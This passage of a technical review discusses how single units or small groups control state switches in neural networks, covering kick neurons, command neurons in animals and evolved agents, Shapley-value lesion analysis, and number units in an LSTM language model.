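Lee DeVille, Vanden-Eijnden and Muratov (2005), in *Two distinct mechanisms of coherence in randomly perturbed dynamical systems*, distinguish this effect from coherence resonance, which arises only when a system is close to oscillating by itself and hardly depends on the strength of the noise. Eigenvalue pairs close to the point where rotation becomes self-sustaining, and timing that doesn't respond to noise strength, look more like coherence resonance, but this evidence isn't enough to justify changing the label. The evidence for the kick neurons comes from the wiring and the silencing, so it doesn't depend on which label is correct.

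### How far the circuit recurs

Torre and colleagues trained 150 networks, but their detailed analyses use only six, one for each hidden Markov model. They trained three copies of each configuration from different random starting weights and kept only those that converged. They report that failures became more common as the number of hidden states grew, but not how many networks failed. Excluding failures is reasonable in a study of working solutions, though it means the kick circuit finding applies only to networks that learned the task. Because the main analyses use one network per model, we also don't yet know how often successful networks solve the task in some other way.

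The evidence also thins out from model to model:

| Model | Clusters, kick-zones and transitions | Weights of the kick circuit | Silencing and doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two states | shown | shown | shown |
| Chains of three to five | shown | shown | not shown |
| Three states, fully connected | shown | shown | not shown |
| Ring of four | shown | not shown | not shown |

The networks trained on chains closely repeat the two-state wiring, with two groups of kick neurons, two integrating populations and the same connection signs. This is only a modest generalisation, since these networks have the same two slow regions.

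In the fully connected model, activity splits into three flat subspaces, each with an orbit between one pair of slow regions, and the weights show the familiar pattern in each subspace. The groups of kick neurons are the same in all three, and they excite themselves and inhibit one another. The integrating populations had to be identified separately in each subspace. Torre and colleagues describe one motif that the network reuses as a module, which seems fair for the kick neurons. The integrating populations look more like one large pool that divides differently depending on which transition is under way.

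For the ring, the paper shows the orbits and the three zones but no weights, so the kick circuit is a plausible guess there. The limitations the paper itself lists are that all its models have symmetric transitions and only two or three kinds of output, whereas real behaviour is asymmetric and more varied. It mentions preliminary analyses of animal behaviour that point to the same mechanism, but gives no data from them.

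Even for the two-state network, an account based on six units and two populations is only a rough description of a system with 37,950 weights. *AlgZoo uninterpreted models with fewer than 1 500 parameters*, which studies much smaller ReLU recurrent networks, sets a far stricter standard for understanding a network. An estimate derived from the mechanism should be as accurate as one obtained by running the network on random inputs with the same amount of compute. According to the paper, meeting that standard even for a network of 432 parameters would be a major breakthrough. Nobody has tried to predict the two-state network's switching rate from the kick circuit alone.

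Other networks can switch at random without obvious kick neurons. *Embedding stochastic dynamics in latent manifolds of recurrent neural networks* (2026) describes a way to train recurrent networks, one of them with 64 neurons, to follow almost any random process the experimenter specifies, including one that cycles by itself between several lasting states. The training confines the process to a few shared variables, and each neuron carries some mixture of them, so the switch could be spread over the whole population. Random switching therefore doesn't seem to require a small set of trigger neurons. Torre and colleagues' training produced such a set without being designed to, and the reason is still unknown.

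## Command neurons in simulated agents

The idea that one cell can start a whole behaviour predates the networks of Torre and colleagues. In 1947 the physiologist C. A. G. Wiersma reported that a single impulse in any of four giant nerve fibres makes a crayfish flip its tail and shoot away. Neuroscientists later called such cells command neurons. Some researchers have looked for them in simulated animals, where an experimenter can hold any neuron at any value while the animal performs its task. In agents that evolved to search for food, one neuron switched the network between two modes of behaviour. In a far larger network that controlled a virtual rodent, the researchers silenced and drove groups of units rather than single units, and the effect depended on the units' layer.

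### Necessary and sufficient

In the 1970s, most authors called a cell a command neuron if stimulating it produced a behaviour. Kupfermann and Weiss (1978), in *The command neuron concept*, objected that this test doesn't show whether the cell has any part in the animal's normal behaviour. Their doubts came from a giant neuron in the sea slug *Aplysia*, as they recall in *The Concept of the Concept of Command Neurons* (1990). The cell is a structural hub with very extensive outgoing connections, and it looked like an ideal candidate for a command neuron. But stimulating it never produced a behaviour, and only changed activity that other neurons had already started.

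Kupfermann and Weiss proposed that a command neuron must be both necessary and sufficient for starting a given behaviour, and they set three tests. First, the experimenter records the neuron while a stimulus arrives and the animal responds. Second, the experimenter removes the neuron and checks that the stimulus no longer produces the response. Third, the experimenter fires the neuron in its normal pattern and checks that the complete response follows. Requiring a normal pattern excludes results like the one for unit R in the four-unit network, where unit R caused a switch only when an experimenter multiplied its output by ten.

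The main objection is that groups of cells often command a behaviour together, so no single cell passes the test. In fish, large neurons called Mauthner cells trigger a fast escape. *Command performance*, Kupfermann and Weiss's 1986 reply to critics, cites a 1982 report by Eaton, Lavender and Wieland that goldfish with Mauthner cell lesions still start fast escapes through other pathways. Even the crayfish has a second escape system. When a threat develops too gradually to trigger the giant fibres, a large pool of other neurons produces a slower tail flip that the animal can steer.

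Kupfermann and Weiss had allowed for groups from the start. Several neurons form a "command system" if they are necessary and sufficient together but no single one is. A member that produces part of the behaviour on its own is a command element, and one that only alters what the others produce is a modulatory element. The switch unit K and its copy K2 would form a command system in both the OR and the AND arrangement, although neither unit passes both tests alone. Allowing groups makes the definition more realistic but also easier to satisfy. Any group can be enlarged until it passes, since the whole nervous system always does, so the label is informative only for the smallest group that passes. By 1990 Kupfermann and Weiss conceded that their definition had problems, but noted that a number of researchers had found it useful.

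More recent experiments on fruit flies suggest that the single cell and the group can belong to the same mechanism. About 1,300 descending neurons carry signals from a fly's brain to the nerve cord that moves its legs and wings. Braun, Hurtak and colleagues (*Descending networks transform command signals into population motor control*, 2024) used light to activate three small sets of these neurons, which make a fly walk forwards, walk backwards or groom its antennae. Each time, many other descending neurons also became active. The team then cut off the flies' heads, which flies can survive for hours, and stimulated what remained of the same neurons. The headless flies still walked backwards but no longer walked forwards or groomed.

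The wiring diagram of the fly brain suggests an explanation. The neurons for forward walking connect directly to 32 other descending neurons, those for grooming to 23, and those for backward walking to only 14. Nine further sets of neurons fitted the pattern that those with many partners lose their effect in headless flies, while those with few keep it. Decapitation removes much more than the partner neurons, so this doesn't prove that the effect disappears because the partners are missing, but the match across all twelve sets makes it likely. A neuron can therefore be sufficient for a behaviour because it activates other neurons that produce much of that behaviour, and it may still not be necessary. In *Optogenetic dissection of descending behavioral control in Drosophila*, several types of descending neuron often triggered the same behaviour, and the effect often depended on what the fly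 had been doing before.

### Agents that evolved to forage

Aharonov-Barki, Beker and Ruppin (2001), in *Emergence of Memory-Driven Command Neurons in Evolved Artificial Agents*, simulated a walled arena of 30 by 30 cells. It contains 250 poison items placed at random and 30 food items placed within a 10 by 10 zone in the south-western corner. An agent starts at a random place and lives for 150 steps. Its score is the number of food items it eats minus the number of poison items it eats, divided by 30, so a perfect agent scores 1.

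At each step the agent can move forward, turn 90 degrees or eat. It has to stay still to eat, so every attempt uses up a step. Four sensors cover the agent's own cell and the three cells ahead. They distinguish an empty cell, an item and a wall, but not food from poison. A fifth sensor, for smell, distinguishes food from poison in the agent's own cell and gives a random reading if there is nothing there. None of the agents has a sense of direction. The team evolved agents with and without access to their coordinates in the arena, and with and without a detectable border around the food zone, which makes four conditions.

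The controllers have 15 to 50 neurons. Five or seven are sensory neurons, four drive the motors, and the rest (only a few in the smallest networks) are interneurons. All but the sensory neurons are binary, either on or off. Each of these binary neurons receives input from the whole network, so counting connections can't identify a hub here either.

The team set the weights by evolution, starting with 100 agents with random weights, which scored about −0.05 on average. Agents with higher scores had more offspring, whose weights were a mix of their parents' with random changes to 2% of them. The team ran this for 10,000 to 30,000 generations, and each 10,000 took about four hours on the computers of the time. They also wrote a foraging program by hand and trained another by reinforcement learning, both without memory. The evolved agents did about as well as the best of these programs when they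 had coordinates and much better when they didn't, which was the first sign that they had evolved a memory.

### Holding one neuron on or off

The successful agents alternate between exploring and grazing. When exploring, an agent moves in straight lines, ignores items to its sides and turns at walls. When grazing, it turns to inspect items on either side and stays within a small area. To find what controls the mode, Aharonov-Barki and colleagues held neurons on or off and measured how the behaviour changed. In the successful agents, they always found one interneuron that determined the mode. The agent explores when this neuron is held on and grazes when it is held off, regardless of where the agent is.

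They report averages over 2,000 lives for two agents, one without coordinates and one with them:

| | Steps to reach the food zone | Steps to return after leaving it | Turns towards items at the side | Share of cells visited in the area searched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No coordinates, intact** | 55.7 | 24.2 | 22.5% | 22% |
| Neuron held on | 53.5 | 93.7 | 17.1% | 16% |
| Neuron held off | 113.8 | 15.2 | 30.1% | 53% |
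| **Coordinates, intact** | 45.4 | 13.5 | 23.0% | 30% |
| Neuron held on | 44.0 | 53.5 | 4.9% | 21% |
| Neuron held off | 105.2 | 12.5 | 37.7% | 63% |

An agent that always grazes takes more than 100 of its 150 steps to find the food. One that always explores finds the food at the normal speed, but after leaving the zone it takes about four times as long as usual to return. The intact agent with coordinates is nearly as fast as the better of the two on both measures. The modes are less distinct in the agent without coordinates, whose rate of turning towards items varies only between 17% and 30%, compared with between 5% and 38% for the agent with coordinates.

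The neuron's influence is also specific. The agents could still distinguish food from poison whatever values the team imposed on the interneurons. That ability evolves early and relies on direct connections from sensory neurons to output neurons.

In one agent with an especially simple network, the team worked out how the neuron changes the behaviour. With slightly simplified notation, the states of the four output neurons are

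$$o_t = \Theta(W_{in}\, s_t + W_{out}\, o_{t-1} + b + c_{t-1}\, w)$$

Here $\Theta$ turns a neuron on if its total input is positive, $s_t$ is the sensory input, and $b$ is a constant. The command neuron's state $c$ is 0 or 1, and $w$ holds its weights to the output neurons. When the command neuron is on, it changes each output neuron's threshold by a fixed amount.

Some invented numbers show how this can create two modes. Suppose the neuron for turning right has a constant input of −0.5, an item to the right adds 1, and a wall ahead adds 2. When the command neuron is off, the item brings the total to 0.5 and the agent turns to inspect it. When the command neuron is on, with a weight of −1, the same item gives −0.5 and the agent goes straight on, but a wall still gives 0.5 and makes it turn. One neuron thus switches the same sensors and motors between two different networks. Real animals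 have comparable switches. Carreira-Rosario, Zarin and colleagues (2018), in *MDN brain descending neurons coordinately activate backward and inhibit forward locomotion*, describe a pair of neurons in the fly larva that starts backward crawling and blocks forward crawling. The command interneurons of the worm *C. elegans* also influence its direction.

### A map or a memory of the last meal

In agents with coordinates, the command neuron is off in and near the food zone and on elsewhere. It responds to location, whether or not there is food. When the team moved the food zone to the northern wall, the agents kept grazing in the south-western corner, and their scores fell almost to zero.

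The neuron also stays off at greater distances from the zone when the agent faces north or east, away from the corner. This helps an agent that has just wandered out to turn back. Since the agents cannot sense direction, the neuron may just be slow to switch on, because an agent just outside the zone and facing away from it has usually just left.

A map of the command neuron's activity looks much the same in agents without coordinates as in agents with them, but the pattern moves with the food. Agents without coordinates also coped with two food zones, grazing in one until the food became sparse and then exploring until they found the other. Agents with coordinates grazed only in the original corner. An observer who had recordings only from the original arena could have concluded that both kinds of agent have a neuron that recognises a place, but moving the food showed that only the agents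 with coordinates do.

The other kind of neuron responds to meals. It normally keeps itself on by self-excitation, but eating inhibits it and turns it off, and the agent grazes while it is off. Its remaining input then fluctuates, mainly because the agent keeps encountering randomly placed items and the smell sensor gives random readings. The threshold is about one standard deviation above the average of this input, so a fluctuation eventually turns the neuron back on. It stays off for 4.74 steps on average, and each new meal prolongs the grazing. As in the networks of Torre and colleagues, noise determines when a switch occurs, but only from grazing to exploring; a meal triggers the switch back.

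The memory depends on the conditions in which it evolved. Without poison in the arena, the agents scored 10% lower, even though they could no longer eat anything harmful. The poison had supplied much of the random variation that the memory relies on.

The team also replaced the neuron's activity with an artificial signal that switched off after each meal, while the rest of the network ran as usual. At each step after that, the signal switched back on with probability $p$ if the agent sensed a wall and $q$ if it didn't. With the best values, $p = 0.8$ and $q = 0.1$, the agent scored 0.39, compared with 0.42 for the best evolved agent. This test gives better evidence than holding the neuron on or off, because it shows that a rough record of the last meal, together with wall sensing, accounts for nearly everything the neuron contributes.

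This neuron meets Kupfermann and Weiss's criteria for a command neuron for exploration. Its activity matches the behaviour, the agent stops exploring without it, and turning it on makes the agent explore. The neuron is normally either on or off, so these tests don't force it to an abnormal value.

### Whether the other interneurons matter

Aharonov-Barki and colleagues also took the agent with the simple network, held each interneuron in turn at its average activity, and measured the score. Only holding the command neuron changed the score significantly. Some of the drop may be spoofing, because an average is an unnatural value for a neuron that is always either on or off. But the loss of switching probably matters a great deal, since the team found that agents without coordinates score close to zero if they always move in straight lines or always inspect every item.

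It is less clear whether the agent could still function with all the other interneurons held constant at once. In the 2001 version, the team writes that holding "all the other interneurons" at their averages does no significant harm, and that these neurons merely provide a constant input. In a draft with the same title, Aharonov-Barki, Beker and Ruppin (1999) claim this only for one interneuron at a time. They add that the interneurons' joint activity drives the memory, so a constant input could not replace them. Both versions chart results only for neurons held one at a time. If the draft is right, the other interneurons are a redundant group, so the agent can lose any one of them but not all.

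The draft also describes agents that evolved with the food zone in the middle of the arena instead of in a corner. These agents explored along diagonals and still seemed to switch between modes, but no single neuron was responsible. They don't appear in the 2001 version. Evolution often produced a command neuron in this arena, but a modest change in the task was enough to produce a different solution. The team doesn't report how many agents it examined, so it is hard to say how often each solution arises.

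### The virtual rodent

In *Deep Neuroethology of a Virtual Rodent*, Merel, Aldarondo and colleagues (2019) trained a single recurrent network to control a much more complex body. They based the simulated rodent on measurements of laboratory rats and gave it 38 controllable degrees of freedom, a camera on its head, and sensors for touch and posture. They used reinforcement learning to train the network on four tasks: running along a corridor with gaps, collecting orbs in a maze, climbing out of a hilly bowl, and tapping an orb twice with a forepaw, 800 milliseconds apart. Only what the rodent saw indicated which task it was in.

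The network has two recurrent parts. The core learns to predict future reward, and the policy, which has one to three layers, issues movement commands. Both consist of long short-term memory units, each of which can keep or overwrite an internal store called the cell state. Activity in the core typically varies over 1 to 10 seconds, while activity in the policy changes within fractions of a second.

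Merel and colleagues intervened during the double tap, in two networks trained from different random starts. The rodent controlled by each network had developed a characteristic movement for reaching the orb, such as a rear or a spinning jump. The researchers ranked the units by how much their activity changed during this movement, and silenced groups of the highest-ranked ones by holding them at their mean values. Silencing 64 of the 128 units in the final policy layer disrupted the spinning jump. When they silenced core units instead, the rodent could still jump but sometimes missed the orb. Silencing policy units reduced the success rate more than silencing core units did, at several group sizes.

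To test sufficiency, the team overwrote the units' cell states with the average sequence recorded while the rodent performed a movement naturally. This comes close to meeting Kupfermann and Weiss's requirement that the experimenter reproduce the normal pattern. Overwriting the states sometimes made the rodent spin in the middle of the double tap, depending on its posture and what it was doing, and worked more reliably in layers closer to the motor output. Driving the core rarely produced a spin, but occasionally produced dashes like those the rodent makes when searching the maze.

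The design of the network largely explains why the policy mattered more for movement. Policy units issue the commands, and they receive information about posture and vision through connections that bypass the core. When the core is silenced, the policy can still carry out a jump and loses only some guidance about where to direct it. Training reinforces this division because errors in movement adjust the policy's weights but not the core's. The short duration of the test probably contributed too, since activity in the core changes slowly and holding it constant for less than a second removes less information than doing the same to the policy.

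The experiment therefore confirms a division of labour that the designers had partly built in, but it provides little evidence about hubs. Merel and colleagues compared the core with the policy, but they don't report silencing equally large groups of units that were less active during the movement, so it isn't clear whether the selected units mattered more than others. They also didn't silence units one at a time, so they could have missed a single unit that switches the rodent between searching and tapping. The contrast with the evolved agents may come from the choice of test as much as from the networks.

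Ruppin (2001), in *Evolutionary Autonomous Agents*, argued that evolved agents could also help neuroscientists develop new methods of analysis. Saggie-Wexler, Keinan and Ruppin later extended the approach to a counting task in *Neural Processing of Counting in Evolved Spiking and McCulloch-Pitts Agents*, evolving both networks of on-off neurons and networks whose neurons fire brief spikes. Other work on recurrent agents has addressed two weaknesses of the early tests. Some researchers lesion units in combination and divide the credit among them, which can reveal redundant groups like the one the 1999 draft suggests. Others shift activity along directions that many units share, which can reveal a switch even if no single unit controls it.

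## Every possible lesion of a small game-playing network

If a network contains two copies of a switch, lesioning its units one at a time can miss both. In *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, Kayson Fakhar and Claus Hilgetag looked for such errors in a 19-neuron network that plays an arcade game, which is small enough that they could trace the cause of an error in its wiring. They lesioned every neuron and every connection on its own, then about 70,000 combinations, and the two procedures identified different neurons as the most important.

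An earlier experiment had given researchers reason to distrust single lesions. Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording removed the transistors of a simulated microprocessor one at a time and checked which games it could still start. Some removals stopped particular games, but Jonas and Kording called the result "grossly misleading" because a transistor carries out a simple function and isn't specific to any game.

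### A player with 19 neurons

The game is Space Invaders, in which the player shoots at descending aliens and dodges their fire. A separate network compresses each screen image to six numbers. The game-playing network receives the numbers for two frames, because one frame doesn't show which way a shot is moving. It therefore has 12 input neurons, which have negative labels. It also has six output neurons, one for each possible action, which compete to determine the next action. A single neuron sits between the inputs and outputs.

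An evolutionary algorithm set both the wiring and the weights. The wiring had no feedback at first, but the algorithm could add it. In the evolved network, neuron 0, the output neuron for "no action", inhibits itself, so the network is recurrent.

Fakhar and Hilgetag evolved 32 networks and kept the best. It had reached 1,300 points during evolution but averaged 337 in the tests, so luck probably helped it get selected. Random play earns 148 points and human players average 1,652. The network scored 175 when it received noise instead of the game and 129 when its weights were shuffled. It is a mediocre player, but its score clearly depends on its wiring and its input.

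The team lesioned a connection by setting it to zero, and a neuron by cutting all its incoming and outgoing connections. They tested each single lesion over 8,192 games without retraining the network. Losing input neuron −1 or −9 did the most damage, losing most other neurons made little difference, and losing neuron 4 or −5 improved the score. Of the 51 connections, neuron 0's loop to itself was the most damaging to lose, yet removing neuron 0 with all 11 of its connections, including the loop, did almost no harm.

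### The Shapley value

Fakhar and Hilgetag then scored every element with the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for dividing the earnings of a group among its members. Start with all units removed and put them back one at a time, in some order. Note how much the performance changes when unit $i$ returns. The unit's Shapley value is the average of this change over every possible order:

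$$\gamma_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{R}\Big[v\big(S_i(R)\cup\{i\}\big) - v\big(S_i(R)\big)\Big]$$

Here $n$ is the number of units, $R$ runs through all $n!$ orders, $S_i(R)$ is the set of units that return before $i$ in order $R$, and $v(S)$ is the performance when only the units in $S$ are working.

For example, the switch K from the four-unit network and its copy K2 can each move the network from state A to state B. Performance is the share of pulses that cause the move, and the other units stay in place throughout.

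| Order of return | K adds | K2 adds |
|---|---|---|
| K, then K2 | 1 − 0 = 1 | 1 − 1 = 0 |
| K2, then K | 1 − 1 = 0 | 1 − 0 = 1 |
| **Average** | **½** | **½** |

Lesioning either unit alone costs nothing, but each has a Shapley value of half the performance. With ten copies, each would get a tenth.

If K and K2 instead have the weaker weights, they can switch the network only together. The unit that returns first adds 0 and the one that returns second adds 1, so each again averages ½. Lesioning either unit alone now removes all of the performance. The losses from the two single lesions therefore sum to 0 in the first case and 2 in the second, although the total performance to explain is 1 in both. *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (2026) describes a similar error for paths through a network. Removing one path at a time counts an interaction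 twice, and keeping one path at a time leaves it out.

The Shapley value corrects the total, but it gives a redundant unit and an indispensable one the same score because it averages over tests that measure different things. The unit returns last in one order out of every $n$, and what it adds then is exactly the performance lost by lesioning it alone. In another one out of $n$ it returns first, which tests what it can do with all the others missing. For a neuron in the game-playing network, the single lesion therefore supplies only a nineteenth of the average, and most of the rest comes from heavily damaged networks.

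### A second lesion that repairs the first

Neuron 0 was the most important neuron by Shapley value, although removing it alone had done almost nothing. Input neuron −4 had a large negative value, so its presence lowered the score on average. In the single-lesion tests, the harmful neurons had instead been −5 and 4. Neuron 0's loop was the most important connection by both methods. The connection from −4 to 0 had a strongly negative Shapley value, but cutting it alone had changed nothing.

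Recordings of the neurons' activity showed how the two connections affect play. Neuron −4 drives neuron 0 and the loop suppresses it, so cutting the loop makes neuron 0 overactive. Neuron 4, which stands for one of the network's most frequent actions, depends on input from neuron −1. When that input fades, the network outputs "no action" and the player freezes. If the connection from −4 is cut as well, nothing drives neuron 0 and the network plays normally. The second lesion reverses the effect of the first, which neuroscientists call the Sprague effect, after experiments on cats in the 1960s.

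(One detail remains unclear. According to the paper, neuron 0 responds to the largest of its inputs instead of their sum, and in a maximum a negative input can't cancel a larger positive one. The loop must hold the neuron down in some other way than by simple subtraction.)

A simplified version with only these two connections shows where the negative value comes from. Performance is 1 if the player plays and 0 if it freezes. The player freezes with only the input from −4, and plays with both connections, with only the loop, or with neither. The loop adds 0 if it is restored first and 1 if it is restored after the input, so its value is the average, ½. The input adds −1 if it is restored first and 0 if it is restored after the loop, so its value is −½.

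The loop has a high value only because it counteracts the harmful input. A network with neither connection would play just as well, and Fakhar and Hilgetag call the arrangement suboptimal because evolution added the loop when it could have removed the input.

Shapley values always add up to the intact network's score minus the fully lesioned network's score. In this example both networks score 1, so the two values add up to 0. The paper treats the values as shares of the full 337 points, so a value of 80 would be nearly a quarter of the performance. This is correct only if the network scores 0 with every connection cut, which we can't assume in a game where random play scores 148.

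To measure interactions directly, the team treated two connections as a single element, computed its Shapley value, and subtracted the value that each connection has when the other is cut. A positive result means that the pair contributes more than its members do separately, and a negative one means that they overlap. The measure separates the two cases that the Shapley value alone confuses:

| Pair | Cost of each single lesion | Shapley values | Interaction |
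|---|---|---|---|
| K and K2, either is enough | 0 and 0 | ½ and ½ | 1 − 1 − 1 = −1 |
| K and K2, both needed | 1 and 1 | ½ and ½ | 1 − 0 − 0 = +1 |
| Loop and harmful input | 1 and 0 | ½ and −½ | 0 − 0 − (−1) = +1 |

In the real network, the loop and the input from −4 had the strongest positive interaction of all pairs. Other pairs also showed a Sprague effect, but their number is uncertain because the team used fewer samples for this analysis and chose an arbitrary cut-off.

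### Did single lesions overlook the most important neuron?

The case against single lesions is convincing for the connections. Single lesions gave no sign that the connection from −4 could do harm, and the recordings confirm that it can.

The case is weaker for the neurons. The paper traces neuron 0's high value to its loop, but removing neuron 0 cuts both the loop and the input from neuron −4. Removing whole neurons can't cut the loop and leave that input in place, so the freezing mechanism never operates in the neuron analysis. Something else must give neuron 0 its high value and neuron −4 its negative one. Removing neuron 0 from the intact network has almost no effect, so its value must come from networks that have already lost other neurons, and the paper doesn't examine what neuron 0 does in those networks.

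Whether the single lesion is misleading about neuron 0 therefore depends on the question. It correctly shows that the working network doesn't need this neuron. Cutting the loop has a large effect because it forces neuron 0 up, as stimulation would. But forcing up any of the six output neurons would presumably lock the player into one action, so this effect doesn't make neuron 0 a special point of control.

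The team also calculated how much each single lesion changed the correlations between the neurons' activities. This second measurement would not have exposed the problem with single lesions, because the lesions that changed the correlations most also tended to lower the score most. The changes in correlation had no relation to the Shapley values. Both measurements came from the same single lesions, so neither could detect an interaction that appears only when two elements are missing.

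### Sampling and its cost

Only the single lesions covered every possibility, although the paper describes its lesioning as exhaustive. Nineteen neurons can be lesioned in $2^{19}$, or 524,288, combinations, and 51 connections in about two quadrillion. Fakhar and Hilgetag sampled these combinations by drawing 1,000 random orders for the neurons and 1,000 for the connections. Each order requires about one lesioned network per element, which gives the 70,000 combinations. They played 16 games with each, more than a million in total. Testing every combination of neurons would have taken a large but feasible number of games, about eight million.

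The average over random orders is an unbiased estimate of the Shapley value. Its error shrinks with the square root of the number of orders, so halving it takes four times as many games. The team reports that larger samples gave consistent values.

When there are only a few candidate units, every combination of lesions can be tested without sampling. The six kick neurons in the network of Torre and colleagues have only 64 combinations of lesioned and intact units, and testing them all would show whether a triplet still works after losing one member. The table of results would be more useful here than the Shapley values, which would be the same for three interchangeable units as for three that work only together.

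The method grew out of Ruppin's work on evolved foraging agents. In *Localization of Function via Lesion Analysis*, Aharonov-Barki, Segev and colleagues (2003) gave each neuron the contribution value that best predicted the agent's performance after multiple lesions. These predictions were significantly more accurate than predictions from single lesions. In *Fair Attribution of Functional Contribution in Artificial and Biological Networks*, Keinan, Sandbank and colleagues, including Ruppin and Hilgetag (2004), based the contributions on the Shapley value instead. The early versions needed a measured or estimated performance for every combination of lesions. *Axiomatic scalable neurocontroller analysis via the Shapley value* (2006) introduced variants that required less computation and applied them to agents with up to 100 neural elements.

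Fakhar, Hadaeghi and colleagues (2025) ran a far larger analysis in *A general framework for characterizing optimal communication in brain networks*. They simulated whole brains, with one unit per region and connections taken from brain scans, and tested about seven billion combinations of lesions. They measured how much each region influences the ongoing activity of every other, and found that the most influential regions belonged to the "rich club", a set of structural hubs with dense connections among themselves. The study did not measure influence on changes of state.

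*Who Does What in Deep Learning?* (Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues, 2025) found that in networks without recurrence, the size of a unit's weights can fail to predict its importance. It also found that regularisation, a training penalty that usually favours small weights, can create hubs.

### How much a unit matters, but not what it does or when

A Shapley value doesn't show what a unit computes. In the game-playing network, the values identified two connections out of 51, but the team had to record the neurons' activity to learn that one drives the player towards freezing and the other prevents it. A transistor in Jonas and Kording's microprocessor would also get a value for each game, but those values wouldn't show that it performs the same simple operation in all of them.

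The value also covers the whole performance, so a unit that is decisive for three steps can have the same value as one that helps slightly throughout. This is a serious drawback when searching for units that trigger a change of state. In *Downstream network transformations dissociate neural activity from causal functional contributions*, Fakhar, Dixit and colleagues (2024) therefore replaced the score with the network's output at each time step, which gives every unit a separate value for each step.

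They tested this on a recurrent network of 36 units that continues a chaotic series of numbers. Its recurrent weights are random and fixed, and training adjusts only the weights from the units to the output. One unit's activity stayed between −0.0003 and 0.007, so a search for the most active units would have missed it, yet it contributed a lot to the output. Across the units, the correlation between activity and contribution ranged from clearly positive to clearly negative, partly because a large output weight can amplify a weak signal.

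The formula guarantees that the contributions add up exactly to the output, so this sum can't test whether the attribution is correct, though the team takes it as a sign that it is. A value for each moment also doesn't show when the unit acted. If a unit is missing for the whole run, the output at step 200 reflects everything its absence has changed since step 1, because the network feeds its output back into itself. To find out when a unit matters, an experimenter still has to silence it briefly, as with K in the four-unit network.

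Multiple lesions can be informative even without Shapley values. *State Space Models Naturally Produce Time Cell and Oscillatory Behaviors* (2025) reports lesions in a recurrent network with 50 hidden units whose task is to distinguish stimuli by their timing. No single lesion did significant harm. The researchers then removed units cumulatively, starting with those that oscillate fastest, and accuracy stayed high until about 20 were gone. The network was far less tolerant when they started with the slowest-changing units. Comparing these two orders of removal, out of the many possible, was enough to show which group of units the task depends on.

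## Number and syntax units in a recurrent language model

A network of 1,300 units has too many combinations of lesions to test them all. In *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019) lesioned the units of such a network one at a time. They then used the network's connections to work out what the important units did. Two units carry the grammatical number of a subject, singular or plural, to a distant verb. The connections of a third unit suggest that it controls when those two keep or replace their contents.

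The network performed nearly as well as the best language models of 2018. Transformers, which are not recurrent, have since displaced models of its kind. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) examines a circuit of 500 components that a transformer uses for the same sort of sentence. Researchers have also resumed the search for decisive units in newer recurrent language models, with less clear-cut results.

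### A memory with three gates

The network consists of long short-term memory (LSTM) units, like the one that controlled the virtual rodent. Three gates, with values between 0 and 1, control what each unit keeps in its cell state $C$:

$$C_t = f_t\, C_{t-1} + i_t\, \tilde{C}_t \qquad\qquad h_t = o_t \tanh(C_t)$$

The forget gate $f$ sets how much of its old content the unit keeps. The input gate $i$ sets how much of a new candidate value $\tilde{C}$, between −1 and 1, the unit adds. The output gate $o$ sets how much of the result $h$ reaches other units. Each gate depends on the current input and the layer's outputs at the previous step, so one unit can open or close another's gates.

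Some invented numbers show how a unit could remember that the subject of "The boy near the cars greets the guy" is singular, using a negative value for singular:

| Word | Forget gate | Input gate | Candidate | Cell state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| boy | 0 | 1 | −0.9 | −0.9 |
| near | 1 | 0.1 | −0.5 | −0.95 |
| the | 1 | 0 | 0.2 | −0.95 |
| cars | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | −0.95 |

At "boy" the unit clears its cell state and writes the new value. After that it holds this value and lets in almost no new input. If the input gate were fully open at "cars", the cell state would become −0.95 + 0.9 = −0.05, and the unit would lose the number of the subject.

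### Silencing 1,300 units in turn

The network has two layers of 650 units and a vocabulary of 50,000 words. It learned only to predict the next word of Wikipedia text. To test agreement, Lakretz and colleagues gave it each sentence up to the verb and compared the probabilities of the singular and plural verb forms, such as "greets" and "greet". Accuracy is the share of sentences in which the correct form was more probable, so guessing gives 50%. They generated 600 sentences for each combination of sentence type and grammatical number.

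They then held each unit at zero and repeated the tests. Units 776 and 988 stood out. A dash in the table means that accuracy fell by less than 10%:

| Beginning of the sentence and correct verb | Intact | Without 988 | Without 776 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The boy greets | 100 | – | – |
| The boy openly and deliberately greets | 98.7 | 82 | – |
| The boy near the cars greets | 87.2 | 54.2 | – |
| The boy near the cars kindly greets | 91.2 | 54.0 | – |
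| The boys greet | 100 | – | – |
| The boys openly and deliberately greet | 99.3 | – | 79.2 |
| The boys near the cars greet | 99.0 | – | 78.3 |
| The boys near the car greet | 92.0 | – | 48.0 |
| The boys near the car kindly greet | 99.2 | – | 63.7 |
| The boys near Pat greet | 68.9 | – | 39.9 |

Removing unit 988 seriously reduced accuracy only when the subject was singular, and removing unit 776 did so only when it was plural. The drop was largest when a noun of the opposite number came between the subject and verb. No other unit's removal consistently reduced accuracy on these sentences to about chance, so the other 1,298 units serve as controls, although the paper doesn't show how their effects were distributed.

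The effect of removing a unit also depended on the test sentences. On a collection of natural sentences, removing unit 776 lowered accuracy from 93.9% to 75.3%, but removing unit 988, the singular unit, had no similar effect, so a scan that used only natural text would have missed it.

Zero is not a fully neutral value for these units. Each opens its input gate mainly for subjects of its own number, so the singular unit's store should stay near zero when the subject is plural. Holding it at zero therefore gives the rest of the network much the same signal as a plural subject would. This is a mild case of the spoofing that Li and Janson describe, and it may account for some of the lost accuracy.

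### The connections in and out

The number units sit in the second layer, which connects directly to the output scores for all 50,000 words. Both units have negative values when they store their number, so the singular unit can favour singular verbs only if its weights to them are negative. The unit in the invented example outputs tanh(−0.95) = −0.74 if its output gate is fully open. With a weight of −1 to "greets" and +1 to "greet", it raises the score of "greets" by 0.74 and lowers that of "greet" by the same amount. This multiplies the probability of "greets" relative to "greet" by about 4.4.

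In the real network, each number unit's weights to singular verbs and to plural verbs form two separate groups, with the signs this scheme requires. The weights of two arbitrarily chosen units do not separate this way.

To find out what controls the gates, Lakretz and colleagues first looked for units that track sentence structure. They trained a regression to predict the number of open grammatical phrases at each word from the activity of all units. The regression explained 85% of the variance on sentences it had not seen. A few units had exceptionally large weights. The cell state of one of them, unit 1150, rises between the subject and its verb and drops right after the verb, even if another noun and verb come in between.

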